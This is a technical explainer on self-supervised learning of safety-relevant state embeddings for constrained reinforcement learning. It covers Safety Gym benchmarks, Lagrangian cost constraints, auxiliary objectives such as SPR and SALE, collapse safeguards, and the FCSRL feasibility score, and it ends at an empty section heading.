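# Self-supervised learning of safety-relevant state embeddings in reinforcement learning

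## Why would an agent need an embedding trained for safety?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which marks harmful or forbidden events, and the agent tries to earn reward while keeping cost low. In both settings, the agent receives raw observations, either vectors of sensor readings or camera images. Many agents use a neural network to turn each observation into a shorter vector, an embedding, and choose their actions from it. Self-supervised methods for learning safety-relevant embeddings train this network on extra prediction problems built from the agent's own experience, so that the embedding carries information about which situations lead to harm. Several of the founding papers appeared between 2022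 and 2024.

Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$ and the agent takes an action $a_t$. The agent receives a reward $r_t$, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. A policy $\pi$ maps situations to actions. In practice it is a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over actions. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward the policy will collect from a given state onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 per step. Training shifts the policy towards actions with high critic estimates. Many algorithms also store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random batches drawn from it, so that each transition can be used in many updates.

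In practice the agent rarely has access to the full state. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) explains that the agent instead receives a partial and possibly noisy observation, and that common remedies are to feed in several recent observations at once or to use a recurrent network with a memory.

### The test tasks

Much of the evidence comes from two related suites of simulated robot tasks. The older is Safety Gym, which OpenAI released on 21 November 2019 to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train (OpenAI, *Safety Gym*, 2019). The accompanying paper is *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei.

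Two of the robots are relevant here, Point and Car. Point moves in a plane, with one actuator for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel, so it must coordinate the two motors both to steer and to drive. Each robot can be given three tasks, and a number after the name gives the difficulty, so PointGoal1 is the Point robot on the Goal task at level 1. Level 0 has no unsafe elements.

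| Task | What earns reward | What counts as a cost at level 1 | What changes at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching a series of target positions | Entering a hazard | More hazards; touching or moving a vase also counts |
| Button | Pressing the highlighted button | Entering a hazard, touching a gremlin, pressing a wrong button | More hazards and gremlins |
| Push | Pushing a box to a series of target positions | Entering a hazard | More hazards; touching a pillar also counts |

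Hazards are circles on the ground that the agent can pass through. Vases are small movable blocks, pillars are rigid obstacles, and gremlins are objects that move on their own. (Goal at level 1 also contains one vase and Push at level 1 one pillar, but touching them adds no cost.) In the experiments of Ray and colleagues, the cost at each step is 1 if any kind of unsafe interaction occurred and 0 otherwise. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and starts with a new random layout, so memorising a route doesn't help. In the vector version of the tasks, the observation combines motion sensor readings with a simulated lidar, a ring of distance readings in which each sensor registers one kind of object.

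*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the successor to Safety Gym. Safety Gym depended on a software interface to the physics simulator MuJoCo whose maintainers stopped supporting it after 2021, and Safety-Gymnasium connects to MuJoCo directly. It keeps the Point and Car robots and the three tasks, and adds further robots, speed-limit tasks, multi-agent tasks and more realistic visual scenes with colour and depth images. Ji and colleagues also adjusted the physical parameters of Point and Car to stop them from oscillating, so a score on a task in one suite is only a rough guide to a score on the task of the same name in the other.

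### Limits on cost and the Lagrangian method

Why not simply subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens? Ray and colleagues give two reasons. A designer cannot work out beforehand which size of penalty corresponds to a desired level of safety: too small a penalty leaves the agent unsafe, and too large a one may keep it from learning anything. A fixed penalty also ignores any requirement to stay safe during training. They propose to keep the two goals apart and to state safety as a constraint. The result is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

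$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_r$ is the policy's expected total reward, $J_c$ its expected total cost, and $d$ the cost limit. Ray and colleagues sum reward and cost over an episode without discounting and set $d = 25$, which allows violations on 2.5 percent of the steps. Other papers define the same problem with discounted sums but also report cost per episode.

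The common way to solve it is the Lagrangian method. It replaces the constraint with an adjustable price $\lambda \ge 0$, the multiplier, and looks for a solution of

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda \, (J_c(\pi) - d)$$

Training alternates between updating the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost and adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$ in proportion to the cost $J_c$ minus the limit $d$. The multiplier update is $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0, \lambda + \eta (J_c - d))$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate.

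SafePO, the algorithm library that Ji and colleagues published with Safety-Gymnasium, starts the multiplier $\lambda$ at 0.001, with a learning rate of 0.035 and a cost limit of 25. On PointGoal1, a policy trained for reward alone with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm) ended with a cost of about 48.2 per episode. At that cost, the plain update raises $\lambda$ to $0.001 + 0.035 \times 23.2 \approx 0.813$. For a shortcut that adds 2 units of reward and 5 violations, this turns a net gain of 1.995 into a net loss of about 2.07, so the policy learns to avoid it. If the measured cost then drops to 20, the next update lowers $\lambda$ to about 0.638. SafePO itself uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, so its first update would change $\lambda$ by close to 0.035 however large the excess, and reaching 0.813 would take many updates.

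Ji and colleagues report that a high initial multiplier makes exploration safer but can keep the agent from completing the task, while a low one delays the search for safe policies. A high learning rate makes the multiplier swing back and forth.

Averaged over all 18 constrained tasks in the original Safety Gym benchmark, the Lagrangian version of PPO incurred about 2.6 percent of unconstrained PPO's excess cost but earned only 24 percent of its reward. Some of the lost reward is unavoidable, because unconstrained PPO earns part of its reward by driving straight through hazards. The rest reflects what the agent failed to learn, and a poor estimate of where costs arise is one plausible cause.

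### Why cost is harder to learn than reward

The benchmark tasks give reward at almost every step, since the robot earns a small bonus for progress towards the target. Cost stays at zero until the robot touches something it should not. With 1,000 steps per episode, a network that always predicted "safe" would be right on 97.5 percent of steps for a policy at the limit of 25, yet it would be useless. Even policies with no constraint incur cost fairly seldom. The PPO figure above for PointGoal1 comes to under 5 percent of steps, and the 159 per episode that Ji and colleagues measured on PointGoal2 comes to about 16 percent. As the policy improves, it also collects fewer new examples of violations. Ray and colleagues observe that standard methods without a replay buffer or a learned model must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

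Rare violations make it especially hard to train the cost critic, the network that estimates the cost value, or expected discounted sum of future costs. Its training target at each step is the cost just received plus $\gamma$ times its own estimate for the next step. The cost received is nearly always zero, and the target is then just the network's own discounted estimate. An error near a hazard can therefore spread back through the states that lead there, with few real violations to correct it. *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Cen, Yao et al., 2024) attributes the difficulty of cost estimation to sparse costs, which make the true cost value less smooth and its estimate noisier, and to the complexity of the raw state, which makes even the cost of a single step hard to predict.

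The hazards in the Goal task have no physical substance, so the accelerometer registers nothing when the robot crosses one. Predicting a violation requires combining the lidar reading, heading and speed, because a robot close to a hazard is in little danger if it is driving away. In camera images, this information is spread over thousands of pixel values, and a single frame doesn't show speed or anything out of view. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the problem as partially observable, so the agent has to infer the true state from a history of observations and actions.

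Overestimating or underestimating cost reduces reward. Overestimation makes the policy too cautious, so it avoids passages that are in fact safe. Hogewind and colleagues find this fault in LAMBDA, an earlier image-based agent that trains its cost critic on the worst outcome among several sampled models of the environment. Its final policy incurs less cost than the limit permits, and they argue that it may therefore miss reward it could have earned within the limit.

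Underestimated cost affects the policy less directly. The policy takes routes with low estimated cost, the measured cost per episode exceeds the limit, and the multiplier $\lambda$ rises. Suppose a short route earns 20 units of reward with 40 violations and a long route earns 15 with 10. With correct estimates, the policy switches to the long route once $\lambda$ passes 0.17. If the critic predicts only 20 violations for the short route, the policy doesn't switch until $\lambda$ passes 0.5. By then many more violations have occurred, and all other cost estimates, including any false alarms, weigh three times as much in the policy's objective as they needed to.

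A uniform error in the cost estimates would be fairly harmless, because a higher or lower multiplier could cancel it. But the same multiplier applies to every state, so it cannot correct estimates that are too low at one hazard and too high at the next. Only better information about individual states can correct those errors, which is the reason to work on the embedding.

### Encoders and auxiliary objectives

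An encoder is a network $g$ that maps an observation $o$ to a shorter vector $z = g(o)$, the embedding. The policy and critics take $z$ as input, sometimes together with the raw observation. The simplest way to train the encoder is to backpropagate the policy and critic losses through it, but an encoder trained this way may lose information that matters for safety. In the Goal task, the reward depends on progress towards the target, and the hazards do not slow the robot down, so an encoder trained on reward alone could discard the hazards without predicting reward any less accurately. To retain information about the hazards, the encoder would have to rely on the cost critic, whose training signal is rare and noisy.

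An auxiliary objective is an additional training loss whose purpose is to shape the embedding. In the general form that Echchahed and Castro give for predictions of this kind, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \sum_i w_i \mathcal{L}_i$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the loss of the main reinforcement learning problem, each $\mathcal{L}_i$ measures the error of one extra prediction made from $z$, and the weights $w_i$ set their importance. A typical extra prediction is the embedding of the next observation given the current embedding and the action. Every transition in the replay buffer supplies a target for it, whether or not anything unsafe happened. Echchahed and Castro count this as the main attraction when rewards are sparse, since the encoder still receives a training signal, and the argument carries over to sparse costs. They are also frank about the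 drawbacks. No theory guarantees that an auxiliary prediction helps the main problem, researchers have found it hard to say what makes a good one, and the weights need tuning.

For safety, the extra prediction can be directly about future violations. Cen and colleagues train the embedding to predict a feasibility score, which is the expected maximum of discounted future costs. A steps-to-cost model instead outputs a probability distribution over the number of steps before the next violation.

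A self-supervised method generally takes its training targets from the data itself, with no human annotation. Predicting the next embedding fits this definition fully, while predicting violations fits it only partly. The violation targets come from the agent's own trajectories, and nobody labels individual observations during training. However, the environment has to report a cost at each step, which serves as a label, and somebody had to write the rule that produces it. The latent model of Hogewind and colleagues, for example, learns to predict the next observation, the reward and the binary cost together. Such a cost is easy to obtain in a simulator, because the program has the exact position of every hazard, but a physical robot would need a sensor or a person to detect the violation.

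### Three meanings of "safer"

A claim that an embedding makes an agent safer can mean that the agent commits fewer violations during training, that its final policy stays within its cost limit, or that its final policy earns more reward at the same cost. An embedding can improve one of these measures without improving the others.

To measure violations during training, Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps. With a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.025 means that training episodes met the limit on average. Their Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps, so a run at exactly this rate would contain 250,000 unsafe steps. These do no damage in a simulator, but for a robot that learns in the real world, the number of unsafe steps would matter most. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe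 Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many benchmark studies compare only the reward and cost of the final policy, which leaves out violations during training.

Comparing an agent's final cost with the limit is closer to a pass-or-fail test than to a graded score. Ray and colleagues suggest ranking every agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that stays within it. Among those that stay within it, lower reward or a higher cost rate counts against an agent.

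Under the Lagrangian method, a better embedding mostly shows its benefit as higher reward rather than lower final cost. While the policy's cost exceeds the limit, the multiplier rises and pushes cost down. Once cost is below the limit, the multiplier falls and the policy can take more risk for more reward. Cost therefore tends to settle at the limit whatever the quality of the embedding. Suppose a better encoder allows the agent to pass between two hazards without touching either. Measured cost drops, the multiplier falls, and the agent takes faster, riskier routes that earn more reward, until cost is back near the limit of 25. In experiments by Cen and colleagues, the final cost of most of the embedding methods they compare converges to the preset limit.

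Final cost does not always settle at the limit. If a policy trained for reward alone already meets the limit, the constraint has no effect and cost settles below it. The method can also miss its target. In tests by Ji and colleagues with a limit of 25, the Lagrangian version of PPO ended at a cost of about 37.6 on PointGoal1 and 9.8 on CarGoal1. When the baseline misses the limit by that much, a better embedding can still improve final cost, and comparing rewards alone is misleading because the agent with the higher reward may have achieved it by committing more violations.

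## How can an encoder learn from observations alone?

General-purpose auxiliary objectives train the encoder $g$ on transitions from the replay buffer, without using the reward or the cost. Each transition consists of an observation $o_t$, the action $a_t$ and the next observation $o_{t+1}$. The objectives differ in what a network predicts from the embedding $z_t = g(o_t)$, and this largely determines which details of the observation the embedding keeps.

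### Predicting observations, embeddings and actions

Reconstruction uses the current observation as its own target. A decoder $d$ maps the embedding back to an observation, and the encoder and decoder train together to reduce the squared error

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert d(g(o_t)) - o_t \rVert^2$$

An embedding is much shorter than an image, so the encoder cannot keep everything. It reduces the reconstruction error most by keeping whatever covers many pixels. The loss doesn't use actions or later time steps, so it doesn't directly train the embedding to capture how the environment changes.

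A forward model adds that tie. A network $f$ takes $z_t$ and $a_t$ and outputs a probability distribution over the next observation. The loss, in the form that Cen and colleagues use for one of their baselines, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{raw}} = -\log P(o_{t+1} \mid f(z_t, a_t))$$

With a Gaussian of fixed width, the loss amounts to a squared error. To predict where a robot will be after an action, the embedding needs the robot's speed and heading as well as its position. But every detail of the next observation counts towards the loss, including details that no action affects.

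A latent forward model predicts the next embedding instead, with the loss $-\log P(z_{t+1} \mid f(z_t, a_t))$, so no network has to produce pixels. The encoder can also drop details that are hard to predict, such as a flickering texture, because this removes them from the prediction target too. The risk is that the encoder drops all information about the observation.

An inverse model predicts the action taken between two observations and is trained with the loss $-\log P(a_t \mid z_t, z_{t+1})$. Echchahed and Castro explain that this encourages the embedding to represent the parts of the environment that the agent controls. A moving background contains no information about the robot's motors, so the encoder can discard it. The encoder can also discard a gremlin, which moves on its own, even though a gremlin can cause a violation. In the vector tasks, the motion sensors may be enough to predict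 the action without the lidar, in which case the encoder can discard the hazard readings too.

### Picking the true next observation from a set

Contrastive learning replaces the prediction of exact values with a choice among candidates. In temporal contrastive learning, the candidates are the embedding of the true next observation and the embeddings of other observations drawn at random from the replay buffer, the negatives. A score $z_t^\top W z$, with a trainable square matrix $W$, measures how well a candidate $z$ fits the current embedding. The usual loss is InfoNCE:

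$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp(z_t^\top W z_{t+1})}{\sum_{z \in Z} \exp(z_t^\top W z)}$$

Here $Z$ contains the true next embedding and the negatives. The fraction is the probability that a softmax classifier assigns to the true next embedding.

In a two-dimensional example where $W$ is the identity matrix and $z_t = (1, 1)$, suppose the true next embedding is $(1.2, 0.8)$ and the two negatives are $(0.3, 0.7)$ and $(-0.5, 0.5)$. The scores are 2, 1 and 0, with exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The true candidate has probability $7.39/11.11 \approx 0.665$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.665 \approx 0.41$. The gradients with respect to the three scores are $-0.335$, $0.245$ and $0.090$, so a training step raises the true score and lowers the other two. The gradient is almost three times as large for the negative that scored 1 as for the one that scored 0. If the encoder gave every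 observation the same embedding, all three scores would be equal and the loss would rise to $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

The information the embedding keeps therefore depends on the negatives. Echchahed and Castro note that learning stalls when the negatives are too easy, that overly hard ones can also hinder it, and that the method needs large batches. Easy negatives are likely in Safety Gym because each episode has a new layout. The encoder may be able to reject observations from other episodes using only the rough layout, without encoding the exact position of the nearest hazard.

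*CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) applies InfoNCE to images without any prediction over time. The agent makes two randomly altered versions of a stack of consecutive frames, for example by cropping. One version passes through the encoder and the other through a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The encoder is trained to make the first embedding match the second better than it matches the embeddings of other stacks in the batch. The embedding therefore keeps whatever both survives the alterations and distinguishes one stack from another.

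After 100,000 steps on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks, CURL's median performance was 1.9 times that of Dreamer, an agent with a learned world model. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues, 2020) cites later results from RAD, an agent that only adds altered images to its training data. Those results suggest that most of CURL's benefit comes from the altered images rather than its contrastive loss.

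### Representation collapse

A latent forward model has a trivial solution in which the encoder maps every observation to the same vector and the predictor always outputs that vector. The prediction is then perfect, but the embedding contains no information. This failure is called representation collapse. In a milder form, the embeddings still vary but fill only a few of the available dimensions, so many of their entries are redundant. Predicting the next embedding needs other safeguards because, unlike reconstruction, inverse models and InfoNCE, it doesn't penalise a constant embedding.

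One safeguard is to stop the gradient at the target. The training step then moves the prediction towards the target embedding but doesn't move the target towards the prediction. Another is a target encoder $\bar g$, a slowly updated copy of the encoder that computes the target embeddings $\bar z = \bar g(o)$. Its weights $\bar\theta$ follow the weights $\theta$ of the main encoder by a moving average:

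$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau \bar\theta + (1 - \tau)\theta$$

With $\tau = 0.99$, the target encoder takes about 69 updates to absorb half of a change in the main encoder. Gradients never reach $\bar\theta$, so using a target encoder always involves a stopped gradient.

Normalisation prevents the encoder from reducing its error just by shrinking the embeddings. Suppose the target is $(3, 4)$ and the prediction is $(3, 5)$, a squared error of 1. Scaling both vectors to a tenth of their length reduces the error to 0.01, although the prediction is no better. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two vectors, so shrinking them does not change it.

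Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, combined a stopped gradient with cosine similarity in SimSiam, a method for learning from unlabelled images. Cen and colleagues adapt its loss to reinforcement learning. For a predicted embedding $\hat z$ and a target embedding $\bar z$, it is

$$\ell(\hat z, \bar z) = -\cos\big(q(p(\hat z)),\ \text{sg}(p(\bar z))\big)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are small trainable networks and $\text{sg}$ stops the gradient. The loss is $-1$ when the two vectors point in the same direction and $0$ when they are at right angles. Only the prediction passes through $q$.

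Chen and He tested what prevents collapse by training SimSiam with and without the stopped gradient. They measured how well a linear classifier could sort images into 1,000 classes from the embeddings. Accuracy was 67.7 percent with the stopped gradient and 0.1 percent, which is chance, without it. In the failed run, the loss quickly reached its minimum of $-1$ and the outputs became constant. Both runs used normalisation and the extra network $q$, so these cannot prevent collapse by themselves. But $q$ is also necessary, since removing it reduced accuracy to 0.1 percent as well. A slowly updated target encoder was unnecessary.

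It is less clear why the stopped gradient works. A constant encoder would still minimise the loss, so the stopped gradient must keep training from reaching that solution. Chen and He hypothesise that training in effect alternates between two sets of variables, holding one fixed while improving the other. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) instead explains the effect by de-centering, in which part of the gradient counteracts the average vector that all embeddings share and so keeps them from all becoming that vector.

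In reinforcement learning, Schwarzer and colleagues tested these safeguards on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps of experience per game. With scores scaled so that random play earns 0 and a human expert 1, their full method had a median score of 0.415. The score fell to 0.278 when the same encoder produced the targets with no stopped gradient, and to 0.040 with an unnormalised squared error. As in Chen and He's experiments, the slow update was unnecessary. Setting $\tau = 0$ gave the best results when the agent trained on altered images. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that the reinforcement learning loss, which also trains their encoder, helps to prevent collapse. An agent that keeps the critic's gradients out of the encoder would lack this protection.

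### Self-prediction over several steps

The method of Schwarzer and colleagues is SPR, short for self-predictive representations. It extends the prediction of the next embedding over $K$ steps. The agent samples a stretch of experience from the replay buffer and encodes only its first observation. A transition model $h$ then applies the recorded actions one after another, each time starting from its own last prediction:

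$$\hat z_t = g(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+k+1} = h(\hat z_{t+k}, a_{t+k}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(\hat z_{t+k}, \bar z_{t+k})$$

With $K = 4$, the fourth prediction depends on $o_t$ and four actions. Its error passes back to the encoder through all four applications of $h$. The first embedding must therefore contain anything that affects the later ones, even if it makes little difference after one step, such as a small sideways drift that adds up.

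SPR predicts up to $K = 5$ steps ahead, but not across the end of an episode. With $K = 1$, the median score on Atari dropped from 0.415 to 0.301, and with no prediction over time it dropped to 0.271. The underlying agent had a median of 0.346 without any SPR loss, so adding one-step prediction lowered the median, though it raised the mean from 0.480 to 0.570. Schwarzer and colleagues warn that a handful of games usually determine the median, so the comparison with the underlying agent is inconclusive. Predicting several steps was better than predicting one on both measures. Longer predictions helped fairly consistently up to about five steps and only in some games beyond that.

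Cen and colleagues use the same rollout with $K = 4$. This horizon is very short compared with a 1,000-step Safety Gym episode, so a hazard that the robot will reach in 50 steps has no special effect on the loss.

### Embeddings of an observation and an action together

Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *For SALE*, apply self-prediction to vector observations. SALE stands for state-action learned embeddings. One encoder computes $z_t = g(o_t)$, and a second combines this embedding with the action into a joint embedding $\hat z_{t+1} = h(z_t, a_t)$. Both train on the loss

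$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SALE}} = \lVert h(z_t, a_t) - \text{sg}(g(o_{t+1})) \rVert^2$$

So far, SALE is a one-step latent forward model. It differs from SPR in how the agent uses the prediction. SPR needs its transition model only to compute a training loss, whereas SALE passes the joint embedding to the critic as an input, giving it features that describe where the action leads. These features would also be useful to a cost critic, because the same position near a hazard is safe with one action and unsafe with another.

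SALE's encoder loss uses a stopped gradient but no slowly updated target. To control scale, SALE divides each embedding $z$ by the average absolute value of its entries, so $(3, -1, 2)$ becomes $(1.5, -0.5, 1)$. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed all normalisation in tests on five simulated robots, the score fell from 7,381 to 4,803 on Humanoid, the most complex robot, and from 8,605 to 7,274 on Ant. Scores on the other three stayed about the same or rose slightly. Normalisation seems to matter less in SALE than in SPR, where an unnormalised loss left the agent barely better than random.

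Training the encoders on the critic's loss as well as the prediction loss lowered the average score on all five robots, so SALE trains them on the prediction loss alone. The larger input also caused the critic to sometimes assign unrealistically high values to actions that were rare in the data. To limit this, Fujimoto and colleagues restrict the critic's training targets to the range of values it has already produced on stored data. A cost critic with the same input could make similar errors about unfamiliar actions, whose safety is the least certain.

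### Vector encoders and image encoders

The encoder's task and design depend on the kind of observation. On Atari, SPR takes a stack of four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, which the encoder has to compress. Image encoders use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Cen and colleagues use four convolutional layers and an embedding of 128 numbers for images, and two fully connected layers and an embedding of 64 numbers for vector observations.

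Fujimoto and colleagues argue that encoding a vector of sensor readings can be useful even though the vector is already compact, because the difficulty of a task often lies in its dynamics rather than in the size of the observation. Their embeddings have 256 entries, more than the raw observations of most of their robots. This kind of encoder adds features, such as the likely effect of an action, that the critic would otherwise have to learn from its own noisier training signal.

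SALE gives the policy and the critic the raw observation as well as the learned features, because an encoder that learns only to predict the next embedding may leave out information about the reward or the remaining time. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this choice by changing the critic's inputs. The scores below are averages over 10 runs after 1 million steps.

| Critic input | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
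|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both embeddings, raw observation and action | 17,123 | 3,361 | 5,718 | 8,605 | 7,381 |
| Both embeddings only | 17,042 | 2,268 | 5,486 | 8,546 | 6,449 |
| Joint embedding only | 15,410 | 2,781 | 5,205 | 7,916 | 5,551 |
| Raw observation and action only | 12,776 | 2,929 | 4,938 | 5,695 | 6,209 |

The full input has the highest average on every robot. Removing the raw observation and action lowers the average substantially for Hopper and Humanoid, but negligibly for HalfCheetah and Ant. The Hopper figures vary widely between runs, so small differences there mean little.

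Later results also favor giving the agent the raw observation along with the embedding. Cen and colleagues' agent lost more than half of its reward on PointGoal2 when it received only the embedding. *Beyond Isolation* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on 18 simulated control tasks, with 8 runs each. Adding the raw observation and action to the learned features improved performance by 24.72 percent on locomotion tasks and 11.51 percent on manipulation tasks. None of the 18 tasks had a cost limit.

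Keeping the raw observation as an input also helps a safe agent, because if the encoder drops a hazard reading, the cost critic still receives it in the raw vector. Image-based agents usually lack this fallback. They encode the image so that the policy and critic don't have to process pixels, which means those networks can't use any information the encoder discards.

### Why none of these objectives singles out hazards

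If a designer changed the Goal task at level 1 so that touching the vase had a cost and entering a hazard had none, every loss in this section would keep the same value on the same stored trajectories, because none of these losses contains the cost. An encoder trained on them alone therefore cannot learn which object is dangerous. If it keeps information about the hazards, that is because the information helps predict something other than the cost.

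Whether an encoder trained on observations alone learns about hazards depends on its objective and on what the observations contain. The robot moves the same way with or without hazards, so a model that predicts only its motion can ignore them. A model that predicts the whole next vector observation can't ignore them, because the vector includes lidar readings for hazards. But its objective gives the same weight to the lidar readings for the harmless vase.

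An encoder trained to reconstruct images can miss a small hazard because the hazard contributes little to the reconstruction error. Suppose a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, shows a hazard that covers 36 pixels. A reconstruction that replaces the hazard with plain floor is wrong by 0.5 on each of these pixels, which adds $36 \times 0.25 = 9$ to the squared error. An error of only 0.05 on each of the other 4,060 pixels adds about 10.2, so a slightly wrong shade of floor adds more error than a missing hazard. Echchahed and Castro identify this as a common failure of reconstruction, in which the encoder preserves irrelevant detail when the features that matter occupy a small part of a noisy observation.

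A moving background makes the problem worse. If traffic passes behind the robot's work area, many pixels change at every step, and their error can dominate the loss of a model that predicts the next image. A latent forward model can discard the traffic, but its objective doesn't encourage this if the traffic moves steadily and is easy to predict. With InfoNCE, a background that differs between episodes can be enough to identify the true next observation. Only an inverse model's objective clearly encourages discarding the traffic, and it encourages discarding gremlins for the same reason.

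SPR randomly varies the colours of its training images, which teaches the encoder to disregard colour. If the correct button in the Button task differed from the wrong ones only in colour, the encoder could fail to tell them apart, even though pressing the correct one earns reward and pressing a wrong one incurs cost. Echchahed and Castro warn more generally that alterations unsuited to a task may interfere with learning its critical features.

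Work from 2025 and 2026 does not identify a single best objective. Echchahed and Castro recommend contrastive learning where negatives are plentiful, and self-prediction or other methods without negatives where batches are small. They also report that a latent forward model can collapse in distracting scenes unless it is trained with a further objective, such as predicting the reward. Reward prediction made little difference in *For SALE*, but the robots in that study had vector observations with no distractions.

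Zhao and colleagues include such anchors by training their encoder to predict the reward, the next embedding and whether the episode ends. Adding this encoder to a standard agent reduced performance on locomotion tasks until they also changed the network architecture to make training more stable. Predicting the reward and the end of the episode would not reliably preserve information about the hazards in the Goal task, because the reward can be predicted without them and all episodes have the same length. Predicting the end of an episode would teach the encoder about danger only in tasks where a violation, such as a crash, ends the episode.

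## How does predicting future violations shape the embedding?

Feasibility Consistent Safe Reinforcement Learning (FCSRL), the method of Cen and colleagues, adds a prediction target that depends on the cost. A small network predicts from the embedding whether a violation lies ahead and how soon, and its errors also train the encoder. Predicting observations, embeddings or actions does not teach the encoder which objects are dangerous, because none of those targets contains the cost. If a designer moved the cost from the hazards to the vase, the violation targets would change on the same stored trajectories, and training would push the encoder to represent the vase.

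### The feasibility score

The target is the feasibility score. For an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$, it is the expected maximum of the discounted costs:

$$F^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\max_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t c_t\Big]$$

With a binary cost, the maximum discounted cost depends only on the first violation, because discounting makes every later one smaller. It is $\gamma^N$ if the first violation comes after $N$ steps, and 0 if there is never a violation. Cen and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.99$, so a violation at the current step gives 1, one 50 steps ahead gives about 0.61, and one 200 steps ahead gives about 0.13. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) studies the same quantity for deterministic environments and calls it the constraint decay function.

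To learn the score from single transitions, the agent needs a recursion. Along one trajectory, it follows from separating the current cost from the rest:

$$F_t = \max(c_t,\ \gamma c_{t+1},\ \gamma^2 c_{t+2}, \dots) = \max(c_t,\ \gamma F_{t+1})$$

When the policy or the environment is random, the score is an average over many trajectories, and the recursion fails for costs of arbitrary size. Suppose the current cost is 0.5 and the discounted maximum of later costs is either 0 or 0.9, with equal probability. The expected maximum is $(0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7$. But the recursion takes the larger of 0.5 and the average of the later values, 0.45, so it returns 0.5.

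Binary costs avoid this problem. If $c = 1$, the maximum has already reached its largest possible value and the score is 1 whatever happens next. If $c = 0$, the score is $\gamma$ times the expected score at the next step. Both cases fit in one line:

$$F^\pi(s,a) = \max\big(c,\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[F^\pi(s',a')]\big) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[F^\pi(s',a')]$$

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) used this recursion before FCSRL to train a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future failure. The agent discarded any action whose estimate exceeded a threshold. FCSRL uses its score only to train the encoder, not to choose actions.

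### One training update, step by step

For each update, the agent takes $K = 4$ consecutive transitions from the replay buffer. As in SPR, it encodes the first observation as $z_t$, predicts the later embeddings with the transition model $h$, and computes the dynamics loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ from the prediction errors.

The feasibility head $\phi$, a network with two layers, then predicts a score from each embedding in the stretch. Its target combines the recorded cost with the head's own estimate for the next observation, which the target encoder $\bar g$ has embedded as $\bar z_{t+1}$:

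$$\bar F_t = \max\big(c_t,\ \gamma\,\phi(\bar z_{t+1})\big)$$

The transition model produces every embedding the head receives except the first, so reducing the head's errors also trains $z_t$ to contain whatever determines how the next few actions change the danger.

The head outputs a probability distribution over 63 bins instead of a single number, a technique that Cen and colleagues call discrete regression. They project the target onto the same bins and minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the target distribution. If the bins ran evenly from 0 to 1, a target of 0.59 would fall between the bins at 0.581 and 0.597, and the usual projection would assign them probabilities of 0.42 and 0.58.

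The head predicts a distribution over bins because it takes no action as input. Near a hazard, some stored actions take the robot into it and others steer it away. If half of the targets there are 1 and half are 0.3, a squared error loss trains the head to output 0.65, which matches neither outcome. A distribution can represent both outcomes, but it captures only part of the uncertainty, because each target is a single number before it is projected onto the bins and already averages over everything after the next observation.

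The complete loss for the embedding is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fea}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fea}}$ sums the divergences over the stretch. This loss updates the encoder, the transition model and the head. The policy and critics then train on embeddings from the target encoder, together with the raw observation in the vector tasks. Cen and colleagues choose the target encoder because the main encoder changes at every update, which would add noise to the inputs of the policy and critics. Their target networks move 5 percent of the way towards the main networks at each update, and so absorb half of a change in about 14 updates.

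Since the policy and critic losses do not train the encoder, they cannot help prevent representation collapse. The feasibility loss can help, because a constant embedding would force the head to predict the same distribution for every observation, which gives a high loss wherever the targets differ. But this protects only the information that the score depends on. An embedding that kept only the time to the next violation could still give a low feasibility loss.

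### Bootstrapped and complete-trajectory targets

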